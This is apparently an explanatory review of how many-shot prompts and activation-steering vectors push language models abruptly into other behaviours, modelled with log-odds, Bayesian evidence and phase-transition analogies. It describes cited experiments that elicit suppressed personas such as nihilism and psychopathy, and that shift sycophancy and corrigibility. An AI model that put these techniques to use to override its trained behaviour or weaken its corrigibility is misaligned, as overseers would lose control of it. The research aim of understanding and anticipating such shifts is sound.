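# Sudden behavioural shifts from small changes to prompts, steering and fine-tuning in language models

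## Interventions, log-odds and phase transitions: the background

A language model can go on behaving in much the same way while someone adds more and more to its prompt, and then behave quite differently after a little more. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, produced this effect with yes-or-no questions. They showed a chat model a statement and asked, "Is the following statement something you would say?" One of their sets of 1,000 statements fits a persona that believes life has no meaning. With nothing else in the prompt, the model answers as the neutral assistant its developers trained, and gives the persona's answers a low probability. The researchers then placed worked examples ahead of the question, each one a statement followed by the answer the persona would give. The first examples changed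 the model's answers slowly and later ones changed them fast. Before the count reached 128 the curve had levelled off, with the model answering as the persona nearly every time. (The persona's answer is Yes to half of the statements and No to the other half, so a model that merely became more agreeable would gain nothing.)

Adding examples to a prompt is one kind of intervention, a deliberate change to the prompt, activations or weights intended to change a model's behaviour. The weights are the numbers that training sets, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Fine-tuning changes them by training the model further. The activations are the numbers the model computes afresh for each piece of text, and an experimenter can alter them while the model runs. These three kinds of intervention look very different, and comparing them requires some knowledge of how a model gets from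 a prompt to an answer, as well as a common scale for measuring their effects.

### From prompt to probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The persona questions have one-word answers, so the experimenters can read the probabilities of Yes and No directly from the model's output without generating text.

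Between the prompt and those probabilities lie the layers, which are processing steps that run one after another. At every token position the model holds a long list of numbers, its activation at that position, and each layer adds something to the list. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}},$$

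where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, which is how examples at the top of a prompt can affect an answer at the bottom. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Bigelow and colleagues used for their main results, the list is 4,096 numbers long and there are 32 layers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

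After the last layer the model rescales the activation and multiplies it by a matrix, which yields one score $z$ for each token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

When we divide the probability of Yes by the probability of No, the total cancels, leaving $e^{z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}}$. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the two scores. So anything that adds a fixed amount to that difference adds the same amount to the logarithm, whatever the difference was before.

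### Examples in the prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the name in-context learning to a change in behaviour that comes from the prompt alone, with the weights fixed. They tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on prompts that held an instruction and no worked examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot), or as many as would fit (few-shot). Each example is a shot, and $N$ will stand for the number of shots. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, which limited $N$ to between 10 and 100 for most tasks, whereas fine-tuning typically used thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In one demonstration, models had to remove stray symbols from a word, and accuracy rose with the number of examples, more steeply in larger models. Later models accept far longer prompts, and experiments with dozens or hundreds of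 shots are now called many-shot in-context learning.

The word "learning" can mislead here, because the model may be recognising a task it met in training rather than picking up a new one from the examples. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open which of these happens. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists several theoretical interpretations of the process, including Bayesian inference, gradient descent and linear regression. Bigelow and colleagues use the Bayesian one. On their account, the model acquired many concepts during training, where a concept is a pattern of behaviour such as a persona. The examples in the prompt raise the probability that a particular concept is active. They call that probability the model's belief, a technical term that does not imply consciousness.

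### Steering vectors

In the second kind of intervention, an experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream. Layers also contribute to the stream by addition, so the later layers process the altered activation like any other. Choosing what to add is harder. Experimenters usually add a steering vector, a direction in activation space that makes some behaviour more likely, and they usually find it by subtracting one average activation from another.

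The experimenter collects two sets of prompts, $D_c$ showing the behaviour and $D_{c'}$ showing its opposite or absence, runs the model on both, and records the activation $a_\ell(x)$ at some layer $\ell$ for each prompt $x$. The steering vector is the difference of the means:

$$d = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x \in D_c} a_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{c'}|}\sum_{x \in D_{c'}} a_\ell(x).$$

Features that the two sets share, such as subject matter and format, appear in both averages and cancel, ideally leaving only the difference in behaviour. To steer the model, the experimenter replaces the activation $v$ at that layer with $v + m\,d$, where $m$ is the steering strength (written α in many papers). A negative $m$ steers in the opposite direction, and $m = 0$ leaves the model unchanged. Steering is convenient for tracing out a curve because $m$ can take any value, whereas the number of examples in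 a prompt must be a whole number.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used paired prompts to make the cancellation as complete as they could. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and the other with the alternative letter. Since the two prompts differ by a single token, most of what is irrelevant cancels out, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the noise. They tested a vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, by asking a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model about eating only dessert at every meal. The model replied that this was a great idea at $m = 2$, while its reply at $m = -2$ politely declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat.

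Because single replies are poor measurements, Panickssery and colleagues also recorded the average probability of the answer matching the behaviour on 50 held-out questions. For corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept changes to oneself, the 13-billion-parameter model's average was 0.45 at $m = -1$, 0.57 at $m = 0$ and 0.83 at $m = +1$. For sycophancy, the averages at the same three strengths were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the sycophancy vector did not increase sycophancy on that test.

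The recipe leaves open which layer to steer, where in the text to add the vector and how long to make it, and papers choose differently. Effects depend heavily on the layer; Panickssery and colleagues tried every one and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the smaller model and 14 or 15 in the larger. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes choosing the layer on held-out data as typical practice. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds the vector at every token position, while *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds it only at the last token of the prompt. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) scales each vector to length one, so that the strength alone sets the size of the push, while *Steering Awareness* keeps whatever length the subtraction produced. A strength of 2 may therefore be a far bigger push in one paper than in another, and a tipping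 point in $m$ applies only to the vector, layer and model that produced it.

### Odds, log-odds and the sigmoid

Shots and steering strengths come in different units. Log-odds supply a common scale for their effects. If a behaviour has probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, the chance that it happens over the chance that it does not. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

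They are zero when $p$ is one half, negative below that and positive above it, and they have no upper or lower limit. Where Yes and No are the only answers in play, $L$ is exactly the difference between the two scores at the end of the network. Solving for $p$ gives the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds back into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(L) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}.$$

| Log-odds | Odds | Probability | Change from the row above |
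|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | about 1 to 55 | 0.02 | |
| −2 | about 1 to 7.4 | 0.12 | +0.10 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | +0.38 |
| 2 | about 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 | +0.38 |
| 4 | about 55 to 1 | 0.98 | +0.10 |

Each row of the table is two units of log-odds above the previous one, so each step multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 7.4. The probability nevertheless changes nearly four times as much in the middle steps as in the outer ones, because the slope of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)$. The slope reaches its maximum of 0.25 at a probability of one half, and is about fourteen times smaller, 0.018, at log-odds of −4. Further out, going from −8 to −6 raises the probability only from 0.03 per cent to 0.25 per cent, which a test with a few hundred samples could easily miss.

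Suppose a model starts at log-odds of −6 for a persona's answer and each example in the prompt adds 0.5. The probability of that answer is 0.02 after four examples, 0.12 after eight, 0.50 after twelve, 0.88 after sixteen and 0.98 after twenty. It rises slowly at first, quickly around the twelfth example and slowly again afterwards, even though every example adds the same amount to the log-odds. An observer who records only the more probable answer will see an abrupt switch just after the twelfth example. The tipping point is where one behaviour becomes more probable than another. In this invented case, it can be calculated beforehand by dividing the starting distance from zero by the step size, 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 examples. Real examples need not all add the same amount.

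How abrupt the change looks depends on how much each example adds to the log-odds. Going from a probability of 0.1 to 0.9 takes about 4.4 units of log-odds. That is nine examples if each adds 0.5, but 88 if each adds 0.05, which few people would call sudden.

### Phase transitions

Papers on these shifts often borrow their vocabulary from physics. A control parameter is the quantity the experimenter varies, and an order parameter is a measured quantity that is low in one regime and high in the other. In a ferromagnet such as iron, each atom acts as a tiny magnet, or spin. In the simplest model, each spin points either up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. The control parameter can be the outside magnetic field, and the order parameter is the magnetisation, which is the average direction of the spins. If the material is cold enough, the magnetisation jumps from negative to positive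 when the field passes through zero from down to up. This jump is a first-order phase transition. With no outside field, heating the magnet shrinks its magnetisation smoothly to zero at a critical temperature. This is a continuous, or second-order, transition. For a language model, the control parameter might be $N$ or $m$, and the order parameter might be the probability of the persona's answer.

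A phase transition, strictly defined, is a point where the behaviour of a system is mathematically singular, so a fast change is not enough. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains why no finite system can have one. The formulas for a finite magnet are built from finite sums of exponentials, which are smooth. Adding atoms makes the curve of magnetisation against field steeper, but it becomes a true jump only in the limit of infinitely many atoms. A lump of iron has so many atoms that the difference doesn't matter in practice, but it matters a lot in a small system. For example, a single spin in a field of strength $h$ (in suitable units) points up with probability $e^h/(e^h+e^{-h}) = \sigma(2h)$, which is the sigmoid again. This curve is smooth, so a single spin has no phase transition.

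A steep S-shaped curve is therefore not enough to establish a phase transition in the strict sense. One would also want to see the curve sharpen without limit as the system's size, or some equivalent of size, grows. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, use "crossover" for a rapid but smooth change and reserve "phase transition" for a singular one. The distinction matters in practice because fluctuations grow as a second-order transition approaches and can serve as a warning, whereas a first-order jump may come with no warning in the order parameter. Bigelow and colleagues speak more loosely of phases, meaning regions of $N$ and $m$ in which one concept dominates, and of the boundaries between them.

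Whatever these shifts should be called, three questions about them need answers. The first is whether they happen in real models, and on more than a few convenient tasks. The second is why they happen. Interventions may add up steadily in log-odds, which the sigmoid converts into a sharp change in probability, or something inside the network may dampen small changes until they pass a threshold. The third is whether anyone can locate a tipping point before a model reaches it.

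## How examples in the prompt accumulate as evidence

The invented model in the previous section needed twelve examples because each one added 0.5 to the log-odds. The sigmoid doesn't determine that amount or require it to be the same for every example. Bigelow and colleagues derive the amount from a theory in which each example is evidence about which concept applies, and the model weighs that evidence roughly according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability.

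In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) started from the fact that ordinary documents are coherent. The sentences of a biography share a subject and a style, so a model predicts the next word better if it infers what kind of document it is reading. Given a list of worked examples, the same model infers the concept they share. Xie, Liang and colleagues proved a version of this for an ideal predictor whose training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random text generators with an unseen internal state. Networks they trained on synthetic text also learned from examples in the prompt. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not extend to arbitrary prompts in natural language.

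*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) applied the approach to strings of random binary digits. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) turned it into a scaling law, a formula for how predictions improve with the number of examples. Its terms represent the prior probability of each task, the efficiency with which the model learns, and the probability of each example. The formula matched the accuracy of existing scaling laws on GPT-2 models of several sizes.

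### Prior odds plus evidence

Let $c$ be the target concept, such as the persona that believes life has no meaning, and let $c'$ be its complement, meaning any behaviour that does not fit the persona. The prompt $x$ contains $N$ examples. Bayes' rule gives the model's belief in $c$ after reading them:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{p(c)\,p(x\mid c)}{p(c)\,p(x\mid c)+p(c')\,p(x\mid c')}.$$

Here $p(c)$ is the prior, the belief before any examples, and $p(x\mid c)$ is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these examples if $c$ were in force. The formula for $c'$ has the same denominator, so it cancels when we divide one by the other. Taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum:

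$$L=\ln\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\ln\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\ln\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}.$$

The first term is the prior log-odds, which Bigelow and colleagues write as $b$. It is negative for a persona that training has suppressed. The second term, the log-likelihood ratio, measures how much better the persona explains the examples than its complement does. Since $c$ and $c'$ cover every possibility between them, $p(c\mid x)=\sigma(L)$, where σ is the same sigmoid as before. (The published equations switch between two sign conventions for σ, so a reader who compares them with these will find stray minus signs.)

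All of this is arithmetic except the assumption that two concepts are enough. The complement combines the neutral assistant, a sarcastic one and everything else the model could be into one concept.

Getting from beliefs to answers takes another assumption, that the probability of the persona's answer equals the belief in the persona. Strictly, this means that the persona always gives its own answer and the complement never does. Real models are less tidy, and Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, allow for it by adding a floor $p_0$ and a ceiling $q$:

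$$p=p_0+(q-p_0)\,\sigma(L).$$

With $p_0=0$ and $q=1$ this is the version of Bigelow and colleagues.

For the likelihoods, Bigelow and colleagues use a rule from research on how people learn concepts, in which a concept's log-likelihood falls by a fixed amount for each label that does not match it. Every label in their prompts matches the persona, so the persona has no mismatches and its complement has $N$. If the penalty is 1, the log-likelihoods are 0 and $-N$, and the log-likelihood ratio is $N$. Each example therefore adds one unit of evidence, whatever its statement is about and wherever it appears in the list.

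The rule for answers and the rule for likelihoods are not fully consistent. If the complement never gave the persona's answer, a single example of that answer would rule it out, and a strict Bayesian reasoner would be certain of the persona after one shot. The likelihood rule instead treats a mismatch as only modest evidence against the complement. The formula therefore describes a model that updates less on each example than its own answers would justify.

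### Why later examples count for less

If each example added one unit of evidence, the log-odds would rise linearly with the number of examples. Earlier many-shot experiments had found slower growth, with the log-probability of a model's predictions following a power law in the length of the context. Bigelow and colleagues account for this by discounting the evidence.

They start from the model's loss on the $n$-th example, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to that example's label. They assume that the loss has the form

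$$\ell(n)\approx \ell_\infty+\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}},$$

where $\ell_\infty$ is the level it approaches after many examples, $A$ sets the size of the part that shrinks, and the exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast it shrinks. Adding up the shrinking part over $N$ examples, with an integral in place of the sum, gives

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}\approx\int_0^N\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}\,dn=\frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}.$$

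An undiscounted reasoner would have counted $N$ units over the same stretch. Dividing by $N$ gives the discount, $\gamma N^{-\alpha}$, with $\gamma=A/(1-\alpha)$. Multiplying the $N$ units of evidence by this discount leaves $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, and the whole in-context half of the model is

$$p=\sigma\!\left(b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\right).$$

When α is 0, every example adds the full γ. The closer α gets to 1, the more of the total evidence comes from the first few examples. Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret α as diminishing returns from correlated observations. This makes sense for persona prompts, where the hundredth statement may well restate an earlier one.

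The expression $N^{1-\alpha}$ comes from a theory of training. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on mixtures of tasks. In one of these, the model saw balls drawn from an urn and had to predict the next colour. It could memorise the urns in its training set, or it could estimate the proportions from the balls it had seen, a strategy that also works on new urns. Wurgaft and colleagues treated training as Bayesian inference between the memorising and the generalising strategy. The prior favoured simplicity, and the evidence for memorising grew as $N^{1-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of training steps. After fitting three parameters, they could predict the networks' outputs almost perfectly (the mean $R^2$ was 0.97 in the linear-regression version of the task). Behaviour changed fastest where the two strategies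 were equally probable.

Bigelow and colleagues applied the expression, originally written for training steps, to the number of examples in the prompt, based on an analogy between two power laws. Strict Bayesian updating on independent examples would not discount later examples, so the hundredth would count as much as the first.

### A worked example

Take invented values of $b=-6$, $\gamma=1.2$ and $\alpha=0.4$, so that the evidence is $1.2\,N^{0.6}$.

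| Examples (N) | Evidence | Log-odds | Probability of the persona's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6.00 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 3.15 | −2.85 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 4.78 | −1.22 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 6.09 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 7.24 | 1.24 | 0.78 |
| 25 | 8.28 | 2.28 | 0.91 |
| 40 | 10.98 | 4.98 | 0.99 |

The evidence rises smoothly, steeply at first and then more and more slowly. The first five examples add 3.15 units to the log-odds, more than any later five, but raise the probability only from 0.002 to 0.05. Examples 11 to 15 add about 1.3 units and raise it from 0.23 to 0.52. Someone who saw only the answers would miss the early progress, even though the log-odds covered most of the distance to zero before the tenth example.

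The fitted log-odds reach zero at the crossing point,

$$N^*=\left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

which here is $5^{1/0.6}$, or about 14.6 examples. Without the discount it would be 5. The exponent also makes the crossing point more sensitive to the prior than one might expect. If we double the starting distance, to $b=-12$, the crossing point more than triples, to 46. If we leave $b$ at −6 and raise α from 0.4 to 0.6, it moves to 56.

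These values also show that the derivation isn't rigorous. The power law describes the loss on the persona's answer after a given number of examples, and the formula describes the probability of that answer, so they should agree, but they don't. With these values $A$ is 0.72, and a loss of $0.72/n^{0.4}$ (taking $\ell_\infty$ as zero) means a probability of about 0.69 at five examples and 0.85 at forty. The formula gives 0.05 and 0.99. The power law therefore motivates the shape $N^{1-\alpha}$ but doesn't imply it. The formula has to be justified by its fit to measured behaviour, which is close, and Bigelow and colleagues estimate $b$, γ and α directly from that behaviour.

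### Evidence or copying

A good fit would not show which mechanism produces the behaviour. Many language models contain induction heads, parts of the attention layers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. As the prompt gains more occurrences to copy from, these heads could make accuracy rise steeply without any inference about concepts.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model long random walks over 16 words connected by a hidden graph, either a four-by-four grid or a ring, and scored whether the model's next word was a valid neighbour. When they mixed walks from both graphs in one prompt, the crossing point for the grid came later as the ring's share of the text increased. The fitted prior was also lower for the grid, which has 24 connections, than for the ring, which has 16.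 They interpret this as a bias against complex structures, but with only two graphs, any other difference between them could also explain the result.

In a more telling, causal test, Kowalyshyn and colleagues took the activation at the last token of a prompt from one graph and inserted it while the model processed a prompt from the other. In late layers, this almost fully transferred the preference for the first graph's connections, including connections absent from the second prompt, which a record of local copies could not supply. However, the effect on those unseen connections emerged later in the network, and they conclude that copying and inference about structure operate side by side.

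### Text that is not a list of examples

The formula only works for prompts in which every step adds the same kind of evidence in the same direction, and ordinary text isn't like that. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model rate from 0 to 10, after each sentence of a story, how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. In one story the hero falls into a hole, and the happiness rating drops. The sadness rating rises when he finds frightened creatures trapped further down, and both ratings reverse when he rescues them.

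The ratings followed smooth paths through a low-dimensional space, and simple linear functions of the activations predicted them well. This suggests that the model contains a belief, in the technical sense, that changes as the text goes on. But one sentence may shift it a great deal and the next hardly at all, so the number of sentences predicts little. $N$ has no obvious equivalent in a conversation or a document, so a tipping point stated in shots cannot simply be converted into a number of messages.

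### The coherence objection

The claim that the process is Bayesian can be tested more strictly than by checking how well a Bayesian model fits. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a property that any Bayesian reasoner must have when the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

Their illustration is a drug trial with 100 patients, of whom 50 have reported results. A researcher asks a language model to fill in the other 50, one after another. Before any of them is filled in, the model's forecast for patient 51 should equal its forecast for patient 100, averaged over all the ways in which it might fill in the patients between. The invented patients contain no new information, so they may scatter the forecast but should not shift its average. If $p_n$ is the probability the model gives to some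 outcome after $n$ observations, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,p_{n+k}\mid \text{the first } n \text{ observations}\,\right]=p_n \quad\text{for every } k.$$

A quantity is a martingale, or has the martingale property, if its expected future value equals its present value. A reasoner whose beliefs lack this property expects to change its mind in a known direction, and could already have done so.

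Falck and colleagues had models such as Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 continue a series of random zeros and ones. After 50 observations, continuations of 25 digits mostly passed the test, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Continuations of 100 digits failed more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They also found that the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with added data than Bayes' rule prescribes. The factor $N^{-\alpha}$ is meant to describe this kind of departure.

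*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) moved the test to multiple-choice questions, a more natural task for a chat model than producing random digits. The researchers told an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer the same question repeatedly, with its previous answers in view, and read the exact probability of every option at each step. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, which breaks the martingale property, and then settled. When the prompt began with five answers drawn independently from the model beforehand, most of the drift disappeared. Fine-tuning the model to match its own later probabilities also reduced the drift.

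The model's answers can settle down and still be wrong, though. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 78 per cent when asked directly. When Kim and colleagues instead used the distribution from its repeated answers, it scored 50 per cent without the five starting answers and 78 per cent with them. A stable average also does not establish the martingale property, which is itself necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference.

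The formula $\sigma(b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha})$ also breaks the martingale property, so a model that obeyed it exactly would fail Falck and colleagues' test. In the worked example, the probability after twenty shots is 0.776. Suppose the model now answers another question and its answer is added to the prompt as the twenty-first example. If it gives the persona's answer, the formula raises the probability to 0.811, and if it gives the opposite answer, the probability falls to 0.678. Weighted by their chances, these average 0.781, so the model's own output raises the probability slightly on average. Failing the test is therefore evidence against the stronger claim that the model is an exact Bayesian reasoner, and against treating $b$ as a true prior rather than a fitted starting point, but not against the formula itself.

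The two kinds of experiment also differ in whether the model reads its own answers. In the persona experiments the researchers supply all the examples and the model never sees what it answered, so drift of the kind that Kim and colleagues measured cannot build up as it can in a long conversation.

The formula depends only on the number of examples, but a real model's answer can also change with their order. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) quantified this effect in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They proved that the expected error of a prediction from one arbitrary ordering equals the error of the prediction averaged over orderings, plus an amount that is never negative, so averaging never increases the expected error. In their tests, the total excess error relative to ideal Bayesian predictions was small. After 256 random binary digits, it was 0.020 bits per digit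 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.011 for a 14-billion-parameter model.

Bigelow and colleagues fit their formula to averages over many prompts and report that it describes averages better than raw data. An average can follow the formula even when individual prompts don't. If some prompts flipped the model abruptly at the twelfth example and others at the seventeenth, the average over many prompts could still be a gentle S-shaped curve. So the formula can predict how often a persona will appear across many prompts of a given length, but it is less reliable for predicting when a particular prompt will flip the model.

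Larger models may come closer to ideal Bayesian updating. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that more capable models revise their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' rule. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found that the handling of evidence over several turns improved with size across seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, with updates that occasionally matched the Bayesian answer. Longer interactions have the opposite effect. In the games studied in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), updates were approximately Bayesian in early rounds, then became smaller and less Bayesian. A discount would produce shrinking updates, but $N^{1-\alpha}$ does not describe the loss of accuracy.

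Whether a model reasons before it answers makes a large difference. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a prior, the results of several experiments and the exact probability of each result under each hypothesis, then asked for updated beliefs. Without written reasoning, all the models they tested diverged from the correct answer after a few experiments. The newer models often picked the right hypothesis but gave it too much or too little probability. Fitted values of γ and α could partly account for this error. With reasoning switched on, the newer models came close to the exact answer because they wrote out Bayes' rule and calculated the result. Bigelow and colleagues measured the probabilities of Yes and No without letting the model reason first, so their formula describes a model's immediate response to examples. A model that first works through what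 the examples have in common might cross over after a different number of them.

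## How steering strength changes the odds, and where it stops working

Each further example in a prompt has less effect than the one before, but in Bigelow and colleagues' model, steering shifts the log-odds in proportion to its strength. Adding $m$ times a concept's direction to the activations adds $a\cdot m$ to the log-odds, where $a$ is a constant, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve as $m$ changes. This result depends on assumptions about how a model stores concepts, and it holds only over a limited range of strengths.

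### From a direction to a shift in the log-odds

The derivation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model stores each concept as a direction in activation space. An activation $v$ is then a sum of concept directions $d_i$, each multiplied by the amount $\beta_i$ of that concept present:

$$v=\sum_i \beta_i d_i,\qquad d_i\cdot d_j\approx 0\ \text{ for } i\neq j.$$

The second condition means that the directions of different concepts are nearly at right angles. This is easy to satisfy in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model typically have a cosine of about 0.016, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Related concepts, such as sadness and despair, presumably have much more similar directions.

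The other assumption is that the readout is logistic, meaning the log-odds of concept $c$ are a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, plus a constant.

$$L(v)=w\cdot v+b_0.$$

Steering replaces $v$ with $v+m\,d$, so

$$L(v+m\,d)=w\cdot v+m\,(w\cdot d)+b_0=L(v)+a\,m,\qquad a=w\cdot d.$$

The shift $a\,m$ does not contain $v$, which makes it the same for every prompt. This step needs only the readout. The right angles matter for side effects, because they keep a push towards one concept from moving the log-odds of the others. Bigelow and colleagues also take $w$ to point along $d$, which makes $a$ proportional to the squared length of $d$. (Their main text and appendix define $a$ differently, by a factor of two, but they estimate it from measured behaviour anyway.)

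At the last layer, a logistic readout is nearly exact because the scores of Yes and No are weighted sums of the rescaled activation. But experimenters usually steer in the middle of the network, where the later layers could respond to the altered activation in complicated ways, so the logistic assumption has to be tested there.

Suppose $a=3$ and $m=1$. A prompt that starts at log-odds of −6 moves to −3, and the probability of the persona's answer rises from 0.002 to 0.05. A prompt that starts at −1 moves to 2, and the probability rises from 0.27 to 0.88. The tipping point is $m=-L(v)/a$, which is 2 for the first prompt and one third for the second.

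Bigelow and colleagues found that steering the 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed the log-odds roughly linearly for strengths between −1 and 1. The S-shaped curve held from −3 to 3 for three harmful personas (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism) and from −1.5 to 1.5 for two nihilistic ones. Steering usually worked at only one layer or a few neighbouring ones. It had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The researchers suggest that such a model may represent the concept non-linearly or not at all, or that their method may have produced a poor vector. Until someone can tell these explanations apart, a failure to steer is not clear evidence against the hypothesis.

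### A changed prior or added evidence

Because $a\,m$ does not depend on the prompt, Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change to the prior, the term in Bayes' rule that does not depend on the text. A vector for happiness should therefore raise the log-odds of a happy reply by the same amount whether the prompt is cheerful or gloomy.

Part of this claim can be tested by measuring curves at several steering strengths and many values of $N$. If steering changes the prior, it adds the same amount however many examples the prompt holds. If it worked like five extra examples at the end of the list, the discount would shrink its effect as $N$ grows. With the invented values from the previous section, five examples add 3.15 units to an empty prompt but only about 1.0 to a prompt that already holds twenty. If steering made every example count for more, by raising γ, it would do nothing to a prompt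 without examples, and its effect would grow with $N$. A constant shift fits the measured curves well.

However, such curves cannot show whether steering changes the prior or adds a fixed amount of evidence. Only the sum of the two terms affects behaviour, so a constant can go in either. Steering also has a natural interpretation as evidence. If the activations for persona prompts and for other prompts form two bell-shaped clouds with the same spread, the log-likelihood ratio is a linear function of an activation's position, so moving the activation by $m\,d$ adds the same amount to the evidence term for every prompt. "Prior" is therefore best understood as a label for the finding that the shift is the same for every prompt.

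### A second route to the S-shaped curve

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived a similar curve without any Bayesian assumptions in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. Their model is far simpler than a transformer and has no attention or stack of layers. Each distinct context has its own activation, which training can set freely, and a matrix turns that activation into a score for every token.

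They assume that the vocabulary divides into groups of equal size, each representing a concept (in their example, lower-case letters, capitals and Greek letters). Each context contains tokens from only one group, and every token is more probable after a context from its own group than after one from any other group. They also assume perfect training, meaning that the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed set of words.

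The steering vector is a difference of means, as before. In this model, adding $m$ times the vector has a simple effect. It multiplies the probability of each token $z$ by $e^{mM(z)}$ and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$p_m(z)=\frac{p_0(z)\,e^{mM(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p_0(z')\,e^{mM(z')}}.$$

Here $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability after contexts that show the concept, minus its average after the contrasting contexts. It is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for all other tokens.

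An invented four-word vocabulary illustrates this. The target concept is joy, expressed by "ecstatic" ($M=3$) and "happy" ($M=2$). The other two words are "the" ($M=0$) and "sad" ($M=-1$). The last column gives the increase in cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the word that actually comes next, so a higher value means worse predictions.

| m | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "the" | "sad" | Joy in total | Added cross-entropy |
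|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 5.57 |

The probability of "happy" rises and then falls, even though the word belongs to the target concept. A token gains probability only while its $M$ is above the average $M$ of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Stronger steering keeps raising that average, so it eventually exceeds the $M$ of every token except those with the highest $M$. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that each token's probability has a single peak, except that tokens with the highest $M$ always rise and those with the lowest always fall. They also proved that tokens outside the concept peak earlier than tokens within it. In the example,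 "the" peaks at 0.91, just below $m=0.5$. At middle strengths, steering can therefore favour the whole concept, before stronger steering concentrates probability on one or two words.

The total probability of the target concept behaves more simply. It only rises, and it follows

$$P(\text{concept})=\sigma\big(r+\nu(m)\big),$$

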